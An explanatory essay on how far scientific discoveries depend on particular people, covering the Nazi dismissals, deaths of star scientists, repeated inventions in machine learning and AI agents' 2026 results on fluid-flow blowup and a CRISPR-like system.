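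The losses varied greatly between departments. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians, nearly 10% of its chemists and none of its physicists. A department's losses depended mainly on how many of its members had a Jewish parent or grandparent, rather than on whether its research was already in decline. Researchers can therefore compare departments that lost many scientists with departments that lost few.

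*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares these losses with the damage from Allied bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. According to a 2012 draft of the paper, bombed departments had caught up by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when the data end.

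By 1980, even a scientist who was 30 in 1933 would have been 77, so the departments cannot still have been missing the dismissed scientists' own papers. Waldinger found that the departments had hired weaker scientists in the decades after the dismissals, especially if they had lost some of their best people. Losing a scientist from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for losing any scientist.

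Evidence on hiring supports this explanation. In *Why Stars Matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl found that when a university department hires a star, its existing members do not become more productive overall, because gains among those in related areas are offset by losses among the others. The department benefits mainly by recruiting better people afterwards.

In a separate study of the dismissals, *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), Waldinger asked whether the scientists who kept their posts became less productive. He followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who had lost colleagues in their own department did no worse than those who had not, even if those colleagues had shared their specialism.

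Losing a coauthor reduced a scientist's output, wherever the coauthor had worked. When the coauthor was of average quality, output fell by about 13% for physicists and about 16.5% for chemists. Only scientists who had written with the lost colleague in the previous four years were affected. Azoulay and colleagues, however, found that output fell only slightly more for recent coauthors than for earlier ones, so it is unclear how long scientists keep benefiting from a former coauthor.

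The two studies of the dismissals are compatible. A department that loses good scientists and hires weaker ones can publish much less, even if each person who stayed is as productive as before.

### Why a department's loss is not the world's

Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and the majority found posts at foreign universities, according to Waldinger's 2012 draft, which cites research by Moser, Voena and Waldinger. The main destinations were the United States, Britain, Turkey, Palestine and Switzerland. Max Born lost his professorship at Göttingen in 1933 and continued his work in Britain. His move deprived Göttingen, but not physics as a whole, of whatever he discovered there. A very small minority stayed in Germany, where most of them died in concentration camps or killed themselves, and science lost the work they would have done.

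The same draft estimates that German and Austrian departments published 9,576 fewer papers in leading journals between 1933 and 1980 because of the dismissals, a loss of about a third of their output. This figure includes papers that other universities gained. If a talented chemist who would have joined a German department in 1955 went to Zurich instead, the German department published less, but the chemist may have made the same discoveries.

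When a scientist dies, other researchers may make up for part of the output that the coauthors lose. If a coauthor fails to win a grant, another laboratory receives the money and publishes its own papers. Newcomers may also enter the dead scientist's field. A 5% fall in the coauthors' separate output is therefore compatible with a smaller fall in the output of science as a whole, or with none.

A coauthor's total output is a poor measure of whether particular results went missing. Suppose a coauthor would have written 20 papers with the star's advice but writes 19 without it. Output falls by 5% whether someone else publishes the missing result within a year or nobody finds it for decades. If the coauthor instead writes 20 papers on other subjects, output does not fall.

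These studies measure how far colleagues and departments failed to replace the help, shared expertise and ability to recruit of the people they lost. None of them measured the loss of results, which would require listing the projects that scientists left unfinished when they died and checking whether and when anyone else completed them.

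## What happens to a field after a leading scientist dies

Although coauthors publish less after a leading scientist dies, the field as a whole may not. The physicist Max Planck thought deaths could even help, writing that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a younger generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the fields of 452 star biomedical scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003 while active in research. Their median age was 61. About half died after a long illness and 41% suddenly.

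### Drawing the boundaries of a field

A map of a field based on citations or coauthorship could leave out newcomers who never worked with the star or cited the star's papers. The team therefore used PubMed's software for finding related articles, which compares the words in titles and abstracts and the keywords that professional indexers assign.

Every paper on which the star scientist was the last author in the five years before the death defined one subfield, made up of that paper and its related articles. In biomedicine, the last author is usually the head of the laboratory. The yeast geneticist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and so 12 subfields. One of the papers, on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles. These subfields are very small areas of research, and half of all pairs belonging to the same star had no article in common.

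For comparison, the team looked for papers from the same journal and year that had a similar number of authors and citations, and whose last author was a living star of about the same age. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not. The team compared how the two groups changed, as in the studies of coauthors.

They left out the stars' own papers and divided the rest into those by the star's former coauthors ("collaborators") and those by everyone else ("outsiders"). They could identify only coauthors who worked at American medical schools or had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, so a former coauthor at a German university counted as an outsider. If such people also published less after the death, the true rise among outsiders was larger than the study reports.

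### Fewer papers from collaborators, more from outsiders

After a star scientist's death, collaborators' papers in the subfield fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and outsiders' papers rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so their large percentage fall amounted to few papers. In a subfield with 100 papers, the number by collaborators would drop from 11 to about 9, while the number by outsiders would grow from 89 to about 97.

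The total rose by an estimated 5.2%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 11%. Both changes built up gradually. Azoulay and colleagues report that the outsiders' gains fully offset the collaborators' losses by the fifth year. NIH grants followed much the same pattern.

Most of the outsiders' additional papers were highly cited. The table ranks papers by long-run citations among all biomedical papers from the same year.

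| Citation rank | Change in outsiders' papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The study gives these changes as coefficients on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient for the top 1% of papers, for example, is 0.320, which converts to a rise of 38% (e^0.320 − 1 ≈ 0.38). The changes in the bottom three quarters are too small to distinguish from zero. Before the death, outsiders had written an average of only 1.3 papers in the top 1% per subfield. If they had otherwise kept up that pace, a rise of 38% would be about one extra paper for every two subfields.

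The evidence that outsiders produce more highly cited work after a star's death is stronger than the evidence that they produce more papers overall. In the study's online appendix, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin separate sudden deaths from deaths after long illnesses. Sudden deaths are the better experiment, because a star who expects to die can choose successors and colleagues can plan ahead. Outsiders' papers rose by 14% after long illnesses but by only 3% after sudden deaths, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Their papers in the top 1% by citations rose by similar amounts, 40% after long illnesses and 36% after sudden deaths.

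The size of the effect also depends on what counts as a field. When the team combined each star's subfields into one, outsiders' papers rose by 28% instead of 8.6%, and the total number of papers rose by 25%.

### Who the newcomers were

After a star's death, papers in the subfield by scientists who had never published in any of the star's subfields rose by 12%. Papers by scientists who had done a little work there rose by a similar amount, but papers by those who had done more did not rise. Azoulay and colleagues were surprised that the star's rivals in the subfield did not take over. Most of the newcomers already had careers in other areas. Some were on their way to becoming stars, and papers by people who later joined the national academies of science or medicine, or won appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, rose by 23%.

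The newcomers worked on the subfield's main topics. The number of related articles most similar to the star's own paper rose by 12%, while the number of less similar ones did not rise. But the newcomers drew on different literature. The number of outsiders' papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that cited any of it did not rise. The number of papers that did not cite the star rose by 16%, about twice as much as the number that did.

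The newcomers did not necessarily overturn the star's ideas. The number of papers with the highest scores on the disruption index did not increase. Azoulay said in Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) that the team did not really know whether the newcomers were turning against the star.

Researchers have limited time, so those who start work in a new subfield presumably do less of something else. Azoulay and colleagues tried to check this by following the total output of scientists who worked on related subjects, and found no clear change after the deaths. They conclude that the extra papers at least partly replaced papers in other fields. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because they could follow only scientists who had published in the star's subfields before the death. That left out the newcomers, who were responsible for most of the growth.

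### Why outsiders had stayed away

Hardly any of the stars were in a position to keep outsiders away by controlling funding or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and another three edited journals.

Azoulay and colleagues think the star's standing was enough to deter outsiders. Outsiders' papers rose by 13% after the deaths of stars with above-average citations, and by 4% after the deaths of other stars. When the team divided the stars by funding instead, the increases were 18% for the better funded and 1% for the rest. The philosopher Kevin Zollman suggested to Undark that because scientists have more ideas than time, they may drop one that looks hard to get accepted. The physicist Aaron Clauset added that a star need not do anything to discourage newcomers, because many others in the field have an interest in the success of the star's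 ideas.

The same figures would appear if famous scientists left more interesting questions for outsiders to take up. These comparisons are only correlations, because the most famous stars are not randomly distributed across fields, even if the timing of their deaths may be random. The pattern also seems not to hold for the most eminent scientists. After the deaths of academy members and Howard Hughes investigators, outsiders' papers rose by about 3%, with a margin of error from −7% to +14%. If a star's standing deters outsiders, one would expect a larger rise in this group, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

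Nobody asked the newcomers why they entered the field, which is another difficulty for the deterrence account. Undark points out that some may not have known about the death. Journal editors may also have accepted more papers from other people because they were receiving fewer from the star's group.

### How the star's allies limit entry

A star's collaborators may still keep outsiders away after the star's death. After the death of a more highly cited star, outsiders' papers rose by 14% in subfields where few or none of the star's collaborators had recently sat on NIH grant panels, but did not rise where more of them had. Outsiders' papers rose by 19% where collaborators held a small share of the subfield's NIH grants, compared with 9% where collaborators held a large share.

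Close-knit subfields seem to be harder to enter too. The rise was 22% where the articles were only loosely similar and 7% where they were very similar. It was also smaller where the same people kept writing papers together. Azoulay and colleagues call this evidence tentative, because differences of this size could be due to chance. Among the less cited stars, the pattern for grant panels was reversed, with more growth where collaborators had sat on them.

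In a working paper with the same title, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". They were more cautious in the published version, noting that a few leaders may help a young field by giving it shared assumptions and methods, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks. They could not measure either benefit. They also found that more newcomers entered when the star had been working with newer ideas than others in the subfield, which is hard to reconcile with the view that newcomers were mostly waiting for an outdated leader to go.

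### Whether the outsiders replaced the star

The count of papers in these subfields leaves out the stars' own, so the stars may not have been replaceable even though the count did not fall after they died. On average, the star had been an author of about 15% of the papers in a subfield. Suppose the star would have written 15 of the next 100 papers and other people the other 85. A 5.2% rise in other people's output would add about four papers, leaving the subfield about 11 short of 100.

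The true shortfall is probably smaller, because the star would eventually have moved on to other subjects. The analysis that combined each star's subfields found a 25% rise, which would mean about 21 extra papers by other people, more than enough to replace the star's 15. Outsiders fairly clearly made up for the papers the collaborators stopped writing, but it is uncertain whether they also made up for the star's.

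Even if newcomers made up for the lost papers, they probably wrote different ones. For example, a star might have spent ten years studying how one protein controls cell division. After the star's death, a group from another field might arrive with a new imaging method and use it to study how the same protein moves around the cell. The subfield would publish as many papers as it would have with the star, and they may be better, but nobody would have done the star's experiments.

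The newcomers' papers that were most similar to the star's own increased the most in number, which is some evidence that the newcomers found part of what the star would have found. However, the software compared these papers with one the star had already published, and a productive scientist's next paper usually reports something new.

The study can also help correct estimates of how often scientists are scooped, which miss the rivals who stayed away. Suppose the annual rediscovery probability (h) is 2.5% and grows in proportion to the number of papers in the subfield. With 5% more papers, h would be about 2.6%, and 59% of the star's missing results would still be missing after 20 years, instead of 60%. If one rival had stayed away for every one who competed, the share would be only 36%. So the returning outsiders would make little difference to how soon others found a typical missing result.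 They might make much more difference to the few questions everyone knew the star was working on, because newcomers need not spread themselves evenly across a subfield's questions.

### Late careers, existing results and biomedicine

Most of these stars had already done much of their work. In the appendix, living stars' output of highly cited papers peaked earlier than their total output and then fell more steeply. Losing a scientist at 61 may therefore set a field back far less than losing the same scientist at 35. However, outsiders' papers grew by 11% after the deaths of stars aged 60 or younger, who probably had more discoveries ahead of them, compared with 1% after the deaths of older stars.

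The newcomers could also use all the methods and results the star had published, even without citing them. If the star had never become a scientist, the subfield might not have existed. Soviet and American mathematicians, for example, ended up with different specialities partly because of a few founders. A study of scientists who died at around 61 cannot measure what would have been lost if they had never entered science.

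Biomedicine may be unusually easy for outsiders to enter because it has many small subfields and most laboratories do not depend on one very expensive machine. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to have a greater advantage in fields such as particle physics, where newcomers need access to scarce equipment. The closest test in their data was the 10% of subfields that rely on clinical trials, which often require large organisations. Outsiders' papers rose by about 9% there too, though the estimate is uncertain because there were so few subfields.

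### Citations to the star's earlier papers

A star scientist's death can also change how much other scientists use the results the star had already published. In *Death of the Salesman, But Not the Sales Force*, Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) followed 27,147 papers by 720 elite life scientists who died between 1969 and 2003, along with 454,599 similar papers by scientists who were still alive. All the papers were published before the death, so their content could not change. After the death, the dead scientists' papers received 7.4% more citations a year, excluding self-citations, than they would have if they had followed the trend of the comparison papers.

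A scientist's death could raise or lower citations to their work. The scientist can no longer give talks or recommend the work to students, but friends and former colleagues may write obituaries and hold memorial events. Between one year before the death and four years after it, 49% of the dead scientists received at least one tribute in a journal, compared with 6% of the living scientists over an equivalent period. Citations rose most in the first three or four years after the death, and some of the increase seems to have lasted about ten years.

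Citations rose most, by 91%, for the tenth of each scientist's papers that had been cited least. Citations to the most-cited tenth rose by over 17%, and those to the middle half did not change. The 91% rise is small in absolute terms because those papers had so few citations to begin with. If colleagues had cited a paper once every four years, they would now cite it about once every two.

Some of the extra citations may have been gestures of respect by people who made no use of the work. To reduce this problem, Azoulay and colleagues repeated part of the analysis without citations from the first five years after the death or from the scientist's coauthors and the people who wrote tributes. The papers of scientists who had received tributes still did better than expected. Tributes statistically account for about 40% of the effect of a death on citations, but they treat this figure as only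 suggestive, since scientists who receive tributes may differ from the rest in other ways.

How soon people use a result therefore depends partly on whether anyone promotes it, as Mendel's long neglect also suggests. For these 720 scientists the effect was modest, perhaps because most of their colleagues already knew their best work. Less prominent scientists probably have more overlooked papers but fewer colleagues to promote them.

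## Rediscovery in machine learning

Engineers train nearly all modern neural networks with backpropagation, which at least eight people seem to have found independently between about 1965 and 1987. As with Mendel's laws, how replaceable the discoverers were depends on whether we date the discovery to its first derivation or to when people began using it.

### Backpropagation

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights control how strongly each unit affects the next. To train the network, a computer must work out how a small change in each weight would affect the error in the output. One way is to change one weight at a time and rerun the network after each change. For NETtalk, a 1986 network with 18,629 weights that learned to read English text aloud, a single round of adjustments would have taken 18,630 runs with this method.

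Backpropagation finds all these effects with one run forwards and one pass backwards. It starts from the error and applies the chain rule of calculus. If d(i, j) is the effect of unit j on a later unit i, and e(i) is the effect of unit i on the error, then

e(j) = Σ e(i) × d(i, j),

where the sum covers every unit that j feeds into directly. Suppose a unit feeds into two others, with effects of 2 and 3, and those two affect the error by 0.5 and 0.1. The first unit's effect on the error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. Because the computer works backwards, it already has the later effects when it needs them. The whole calculation costs only a few times as much as running the network once, however many weights there are.

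Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the reverse mode of differentiation, an efficient way to compute gradients, in his 1970 master's thesis. He was studying how rounding errors build up in long calculations and did not mention neural networks. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, reports that Gerardi Ostrowski had used the method about five years earlier to model chemical processes. Bernt Speelpenning reached it by 1980 while trying to generate efficient computer code. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient takes much more computation than the function itself.

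Paul Werbos first developed backpropagation for neural networks. According to an online history, *backstory of backpropagation*, he worked it out around 1971 and used it in his 1974 Harvard thesis, but did not manage to publish it properly until about 1982. That year the psychologist David Rumelhart discovered it independently. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published related work in 1985, and Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known version in 1986.

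The evidence that these discoveries were independent is fairly good. Rumelhart said in a 1995 interview that he had "no idea that Paul Werbos had done work on it", and *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports that his group learned of Parker's work only after their own discovery. The discoverers also took very different routes. Werbos was trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics, while Rumelhart was extending a rule for training single-layer networks. In an interview cited in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton has since confirmed that many people invented the method before his 1986 paper.

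If all eight discoveries were independent, the average gap between them was about three years and the longest was nine, which makes each discoverer's contribution look very easy to replace. But people have searched unusually hard for early discoverers of the method because it became so important. The gap was also longer within neural network research, where Rumelhart's discovery came about 11 years after Werbos's.

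### Derivation, demonstration and adoption

The discoverers of backpropagation contributed different things.

| Work | What it added |
|---|---|
| Linnainmaa, 1970 | An efficient general method, for studying rounding errors |
| Werbos, 1971–82 | Its application to neural networks |
| Parker and LeCun, 1985 | Further versions for neural networks |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | Experiments that showed its usefulness and led to wide adoption |

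Losing Linnainmaa would hardly have delayed neural networks, because almost nobody cited his thesis before the 2010s. Even his work on rounding errors drew little response until the late 1980s, when Griewank, who had by then rediscovered his method, telephoned him. Without Rumelhart, a derivation of backpropagation would still have been published by 1985, at about the same time as his own.

It is less clear who else would have persuaded the field to use backpropagation. Werbos's thesis committee first doubted that the method would work and later said it was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. When Rumelhart explained it to Hinton in 1982, Hinton objected that it would get stuck on poor solutions. He then spent over a year trying to improve a rival method, the Boltzmann machine. When he asked his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation, everyone refused, so he did it himself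 in a weekend.

This resistance suggests that the demonstration was harder to replace than the derivation, though perhaps not by much. Terrence Sejnowski tried the method as soon as Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983, and found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine. Someone who had learned of the method from Parker or LeCun might have done the same a few years later.

An earlier demonstration might not have been possible. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber points out in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that computers in the mid-1980s were 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s. Most researchers in the 1960s also mistakenly modelled neurons as either on or off. Backpropagation relies on the chain rule, which has no useful slope to work with when a neuron jumps suddenly from 0 to 1. Bernard Widrow, whose team used this on-or-off model,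 recalled that they "would have given our eye teeth" for a method like backpropagation. More teams with the same model would probably have failed in the same way.

### Variational autoencoders

Two teams introduced the variational autoencoder within a month of each other. It is a pair of networks. One compresses an example, such as a picture of a face, into a short code, and the other turns codes back into examples. Given random codes, the second network can generate new faces.

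The difficulty is that training involves picking codes at random, and backpropagation can't pass through a random choice. Both teams solved this by writing the code as

z = μ + σ × ε,

where ε is random noise and the first network supplies the average μ and the spread σ. The randomness then enters from outside, and backpropagation can adjust μ and σ as usual.

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted their paper on the variational autoencoder on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra posted theirs on 16 January 2014. Kingma and Welling wrote in a later version that the other team had worked independently, and 27 days would have been very little time to copy, test and write up the method. Losing either team would therefore have delayed the method by weeks, although both relied on backpropagation and the same earlier work in statistics.

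### Highway and residual networks

In 2015 two teams found similar ways to train very deep networks. Adding layers to a network should make it more capable, but in practice networks with dozens of layers had been very hard to train. In May that year Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber introduced highway networks, in which each layer can let part of its input through unchanged. If x is the input and H(x) is what the layer would normally produce, the output is

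T × H(x) + (1 − T) × x,

where T is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, in *Training Very Deep Networks*, reported that simple training methods worked even with hundreds of layers.

Kaiming He and three colleagues submitted their paper on residual networks on 10 December, about seven months after the first highway paper. *ResNet*, a set of notes on their work, says that they trained networks of up to 152 layers. A residual layer has no gate and simply outputs

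F(x) + x,

where F(x) is what the layer adds to its input.

He and colleagues described highway networks as concurrent work. The evidence that the two teams worked independently is weaker than for variational autoencoders, because the seven months between the papers is long enough for one team to influence the other, and He and colleagues had evidently read about highway networks before they published.

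The two designs also differ slightly. If T is fixed at ½, a highway layer outputs half of H(x) + x, which matches a residual layer's output except for scale. But a highway network can close its gates, and it needs extra weights to control them. Either design would work for someone who only wanted to train a very deep network. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, a later paper by the highway team, credits both with making networks of dozens to hundreds of layers trainable for the first time. Without He's team, engineers who preferred the simpler form might have waited longer for it, though removing the gate seems a small step.

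### Schmidhuber's priority claims

Schmidhuber argues that the field often credits people who rediscover a method instead of those who found it first. In a 2015 critique, he objected that a review of deep learning by LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had left out Linnainmaa and other early contributors. His *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025) gives a timeline of the ideas behind residual networks, whose best-known paper he describes as the most cited scientific article of the century.

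LeCun told Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber seems to want all the credit for whoever had "the germ of an idea". Schmidhuber later answered, according to the same magazine, that publication and patent dates should settle such disputes. According to a Chinese blog post, *深度学习大神也撕逼?*, LeCun had argued during their 2015 dispute that earlier users of the chain rule had not invented backpropagation, because most of them did not see how to apply it to machine learning.

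The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a harder case. It uses *attention*, which compares each word in a passage with the others to determine which ones matter. In *The Deep Learning Artificial Neural Networks (NNs)*, Schmidhuber claims to have published a Transformer with a simplified, "linearized" form of attention in 1991. The usual Transformer appeared in 2017, in a paper that did not cite his 1991 work. His group explained the mathematical connection only in 2021.

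If Schmidhuber's 1991 paper and the Transformer count as the same discovery, the second came 26 years after the first. With an annual rediscovery probability (h) of 10%, the chance of a gap that long would be only 6%. So Schmidhuber's early date, which he gives as evidence of priority, would also suggest that the idea was hard to replace. But seeing the resemblance after someone has built a Transformer is much easier than getting from the 1991 paper to a Transformer would have been. Computers in 1991 were also far too slow to show what such a system could do.

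An even earlier resemblance appears in a 1962 book by Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, which contains residual connections according to the online history of backpropagation. Rosenblatt had no good way to train several layers at once, so he could not have used these connections to make very deep networks trainable. Hardly anyone had that problem in 1962, so treating his diagram and the 2015 papers as one discovery would misleadingly suggest a 53-year wait for a solution.

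### Counting repeated inventions

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, April 2026) compares the history of AI designs with biological evolution. It lists 14 features of neural networks that different groups invented three to five times each. It lists five inventions each for attention and for normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Both counts drop to four under a stricter rule that requires different applications and no shared authors.

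Spiro gives no rule for choosing the 14 features or for deciding when two inventions are the same, and these choices can determine whether something counts as a multiple. Karl and colleagues, for example, say that two teams developed the image-recognition networks GoogLeNet and VGG independently and in parallel. The networks would count as a multiple if the feature is "greater depth", since both were much deeper than most earlier ones. But as designs they were different inventions, because VGG stacked layers of small, identical filters, while GoogLeNet combined filters of different sizes within a layer.

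The stricter rule does not show that inventions were independent either. The four inventions of attention it counts are for language, images, video, and combinations of these. An engineer who read about attention in a translation program and adapted it for video would satisfy the rule.

Some of the rediscoveries Spiro counts may not be independent. The four applications of normalisation seem to match four well-known methods: batch, layer, instance and group normalisation. "Layer Normalization" presents its method as a modification of batch normalisation, so it is hardly an independent invention. Spiro acknowledges that AI researchers read work from other areas, and describes the counts as upper bounds.

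Stephenson and Macomber (2026) had a similar difficulty in *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* when they counted the fields that had developed comparable ways to detect tipping points. They counted six to twelve, depending partly on whether they included "domain transfer", in which someone applies a known technique to a new subject. Several of Spiro's repeated inventions may be domain transfers.

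Like the historical lists of multiples, Spiro's list leaves out ideas with only one inventor, so it can't show how common repeated invention is in AI.

### Simultaneous papers at ICLR

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Huang adapted the method that Kim and colleagues had used to find simultaneous discoveries in physics. The method looks for pairs of papers that later work builds on in similar ways. Huang then applied several filters to reduce the number of candidate pairs.

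| Requirement | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| Same year and similar later use | 483,809 |
| No shared authors | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers belong to an identified topic | 162 |
| Both belong to the same topic | 4 |

Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are far rarer in AI than in physics, and suggests that preprints may be one reason. AI researchers usually post papers online months before a conference. A rival who sees one may drop their own project, or build on the new paper and cite it, so work that began in parallel looks sequential.

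For example, suppose each of 100 discoveries has one rival team working on it, and the rivals would finish at times spread evenly over the following year. If each discovery stays private for six months, 50 rivals finish before they can read about it. If a preprint appears after two weeks, only about four finish before they can read it. The discoverers are equally replaceable in both cases, but the second produces less than a tenth as many visible multiple discoveries.

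Huang offers two other explanations. Topics in AI change so quickly that one of two parallel papers may soon become the standard reference. Some papers may also look like parallel discoveries only because they use the same benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. The study does not test any of these explanations.

The low count probably does not need explaining. The citation requirement removed more than 99.9% of the remaining pairs, and it counted only citations from other ICLR papers. The method also left out rivals who published elsewhere. For example, Kingma and Welling presented the variational autoencoder at ICLR, but Rezende and colleagues presented theirs at a different conference, so the method would have missed the pair even if the data had gone back to 2014.

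The filters also don't seem to select papers that made the same discovery. Judging by the sizes of Huang's topics, two papers picked at random would share a topic about 2 to 3% of the time. Three or four of the 162 pairs would therefore share a topic by chance, and Huang found four that did.

Huang also required that neither paper cite the other and that at least a fifth of the papers citing the less-cited one also cite its partner. The first requirement would exclude many true multiples, since authors often cite a rival's parallel work. The second is easy to meet by accident, because a paper with three citations needs to share only one. Only one of the 80 most similar pairs met both requirements and was on a single topic. One of its papers is about the measurements a robot needs to fit objects together, and the other introduces a benchmark for safe handling by robots. Judging by their titles,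 neither could have replaced the other.

Huang also identified 1,119 papers that scored in the top tenth for later influence but had received low or divided reviews. ICLR had rejected 83.7% of them, compared with 69% of all submissions, but a higher rate is expected because Huang chose the group partly for its poor reviews. The influence scores are unreliable for individual papers, since recomputing them with a slightly different procedure gave an almost unrelated ranking. Still, rejection could lead to duplicated work if it keeps other researchers from noticing a result. Huang could not find 71% of the rejected submissions anywhere else, though some had probably reappeared under new titles.

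Spiro's and Huang's results are compatible, because several groups can use the same general idea without writing papers that could replace one another. Together they give some support to the view that broad design ideas in AI recur more often than specific results do. But Spiro's count is probably too high and Huang's too low, so the size of the difference is unknown. Neither study is enough to estimate h, since Spiro does not analyse the time between inventions and Huang considers only papers from the same year. A better approach might be to repeat Hagstrom's survey with AI researchers and ask how many projects they have dropped or changed after seeing a rival's preprint.

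## AI research agents as additional discoverers

The rediscovery rates from human science are based on researchers who usually needed months or years to solve a problem after starting on it. Teams of AI agents can now do some of this work in days. If a discoverer were lost, that speed alone might not bring the discovery much sooner, because most of the delay often passes before anyone else starts on the problem.

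Suppose a result takes a year to find, and the chance that someone takes up the question is 5% a year. Without its author, the average wait would be about 20 years for someone else to start and another year for the answer. Agents that finish in a week would cut the total from 21 years to 20. They would shorten it far more if they were so cheap that people tried ten times as many questions. The chance that someone tries this one in a given year would rise to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and the average wait for someone to start would fall to about two and a half years. This assumes that the agents can find the answer. Until they can, h may stay close to zero, and then jump when a better model arrives.

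### Blowup in the equations of fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with velocity u and pressure p, they can be written as

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,

where ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force, such as stirring. A *blowup* occurs if the motion starts smoothly but the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Whether this can happen was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. If ν is zero, the equations are called the Euler equations.

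Two groups proved four versions of blowup in the autumn of 2026.

| | Euler (no viscosity) | Navier–Stokes (with viscosity) |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, September | OpenAI, September |
| No outside force | OpenAI, September; Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, November | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November |

Levent Alpöge works at the AI company Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster is a mathematician at New York University. They used AI heavily, but their September result built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In a Mastodon post, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described the approach as repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow, which the existing flow then amplifies. Earlier versions needed a rough outside force, but Alpöge and Buckmaster used a smooth one.

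OpenAI gave its own account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents proved blowup for the unforced Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 agents found the forced blowup on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

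The forced and unforced theorems are different results. If a force is allowed, one can choose a flow that blows up and set the force to whatever balances the equation, though it is difficult to keep that force smooth. Without a force, the fluid must reach infinite speed by itself. But the official problem accepts a blowup with any smooth force, including zero, so the unforced theorem from November would also have settled it. Without OpenAI, the Millennium problem might therefore have stayed open for only another 73 days.

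That estimate assumes that OpenAI's announcement did not speed up the November proof. The announcement may have hurried Alpöge and Buckmaster, but they probably did not need OpenAI's method. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao describes their strategy as one of the expected paths. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. The news that blowup was possible can't have been much of a surprise either, since *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (Tao, 2026) had already described such results as "now widely expected".

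It is harder to say when OpenAI would have found its proof without Alpöge and Buckmaster. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that the pair had used a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denies this and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. Buckmaster was suspicious that OpenAI had proved blowup with an external force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. But OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force, so agents could have reached that route without a tip.

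Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the project. OpenAI considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports a firmer denial that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could have influenced the model.

Even if OpenAI is right on every disputed point, its timing was not independent, because the rumour that helped start its search turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster. Still, OpenAI had been training an unusually capable new model since 28 August and would probably have tried it on famous problems soon.

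### A CRISPR-like system in viruses

Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that its AI model had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA, and it is now the basis of gene editing.

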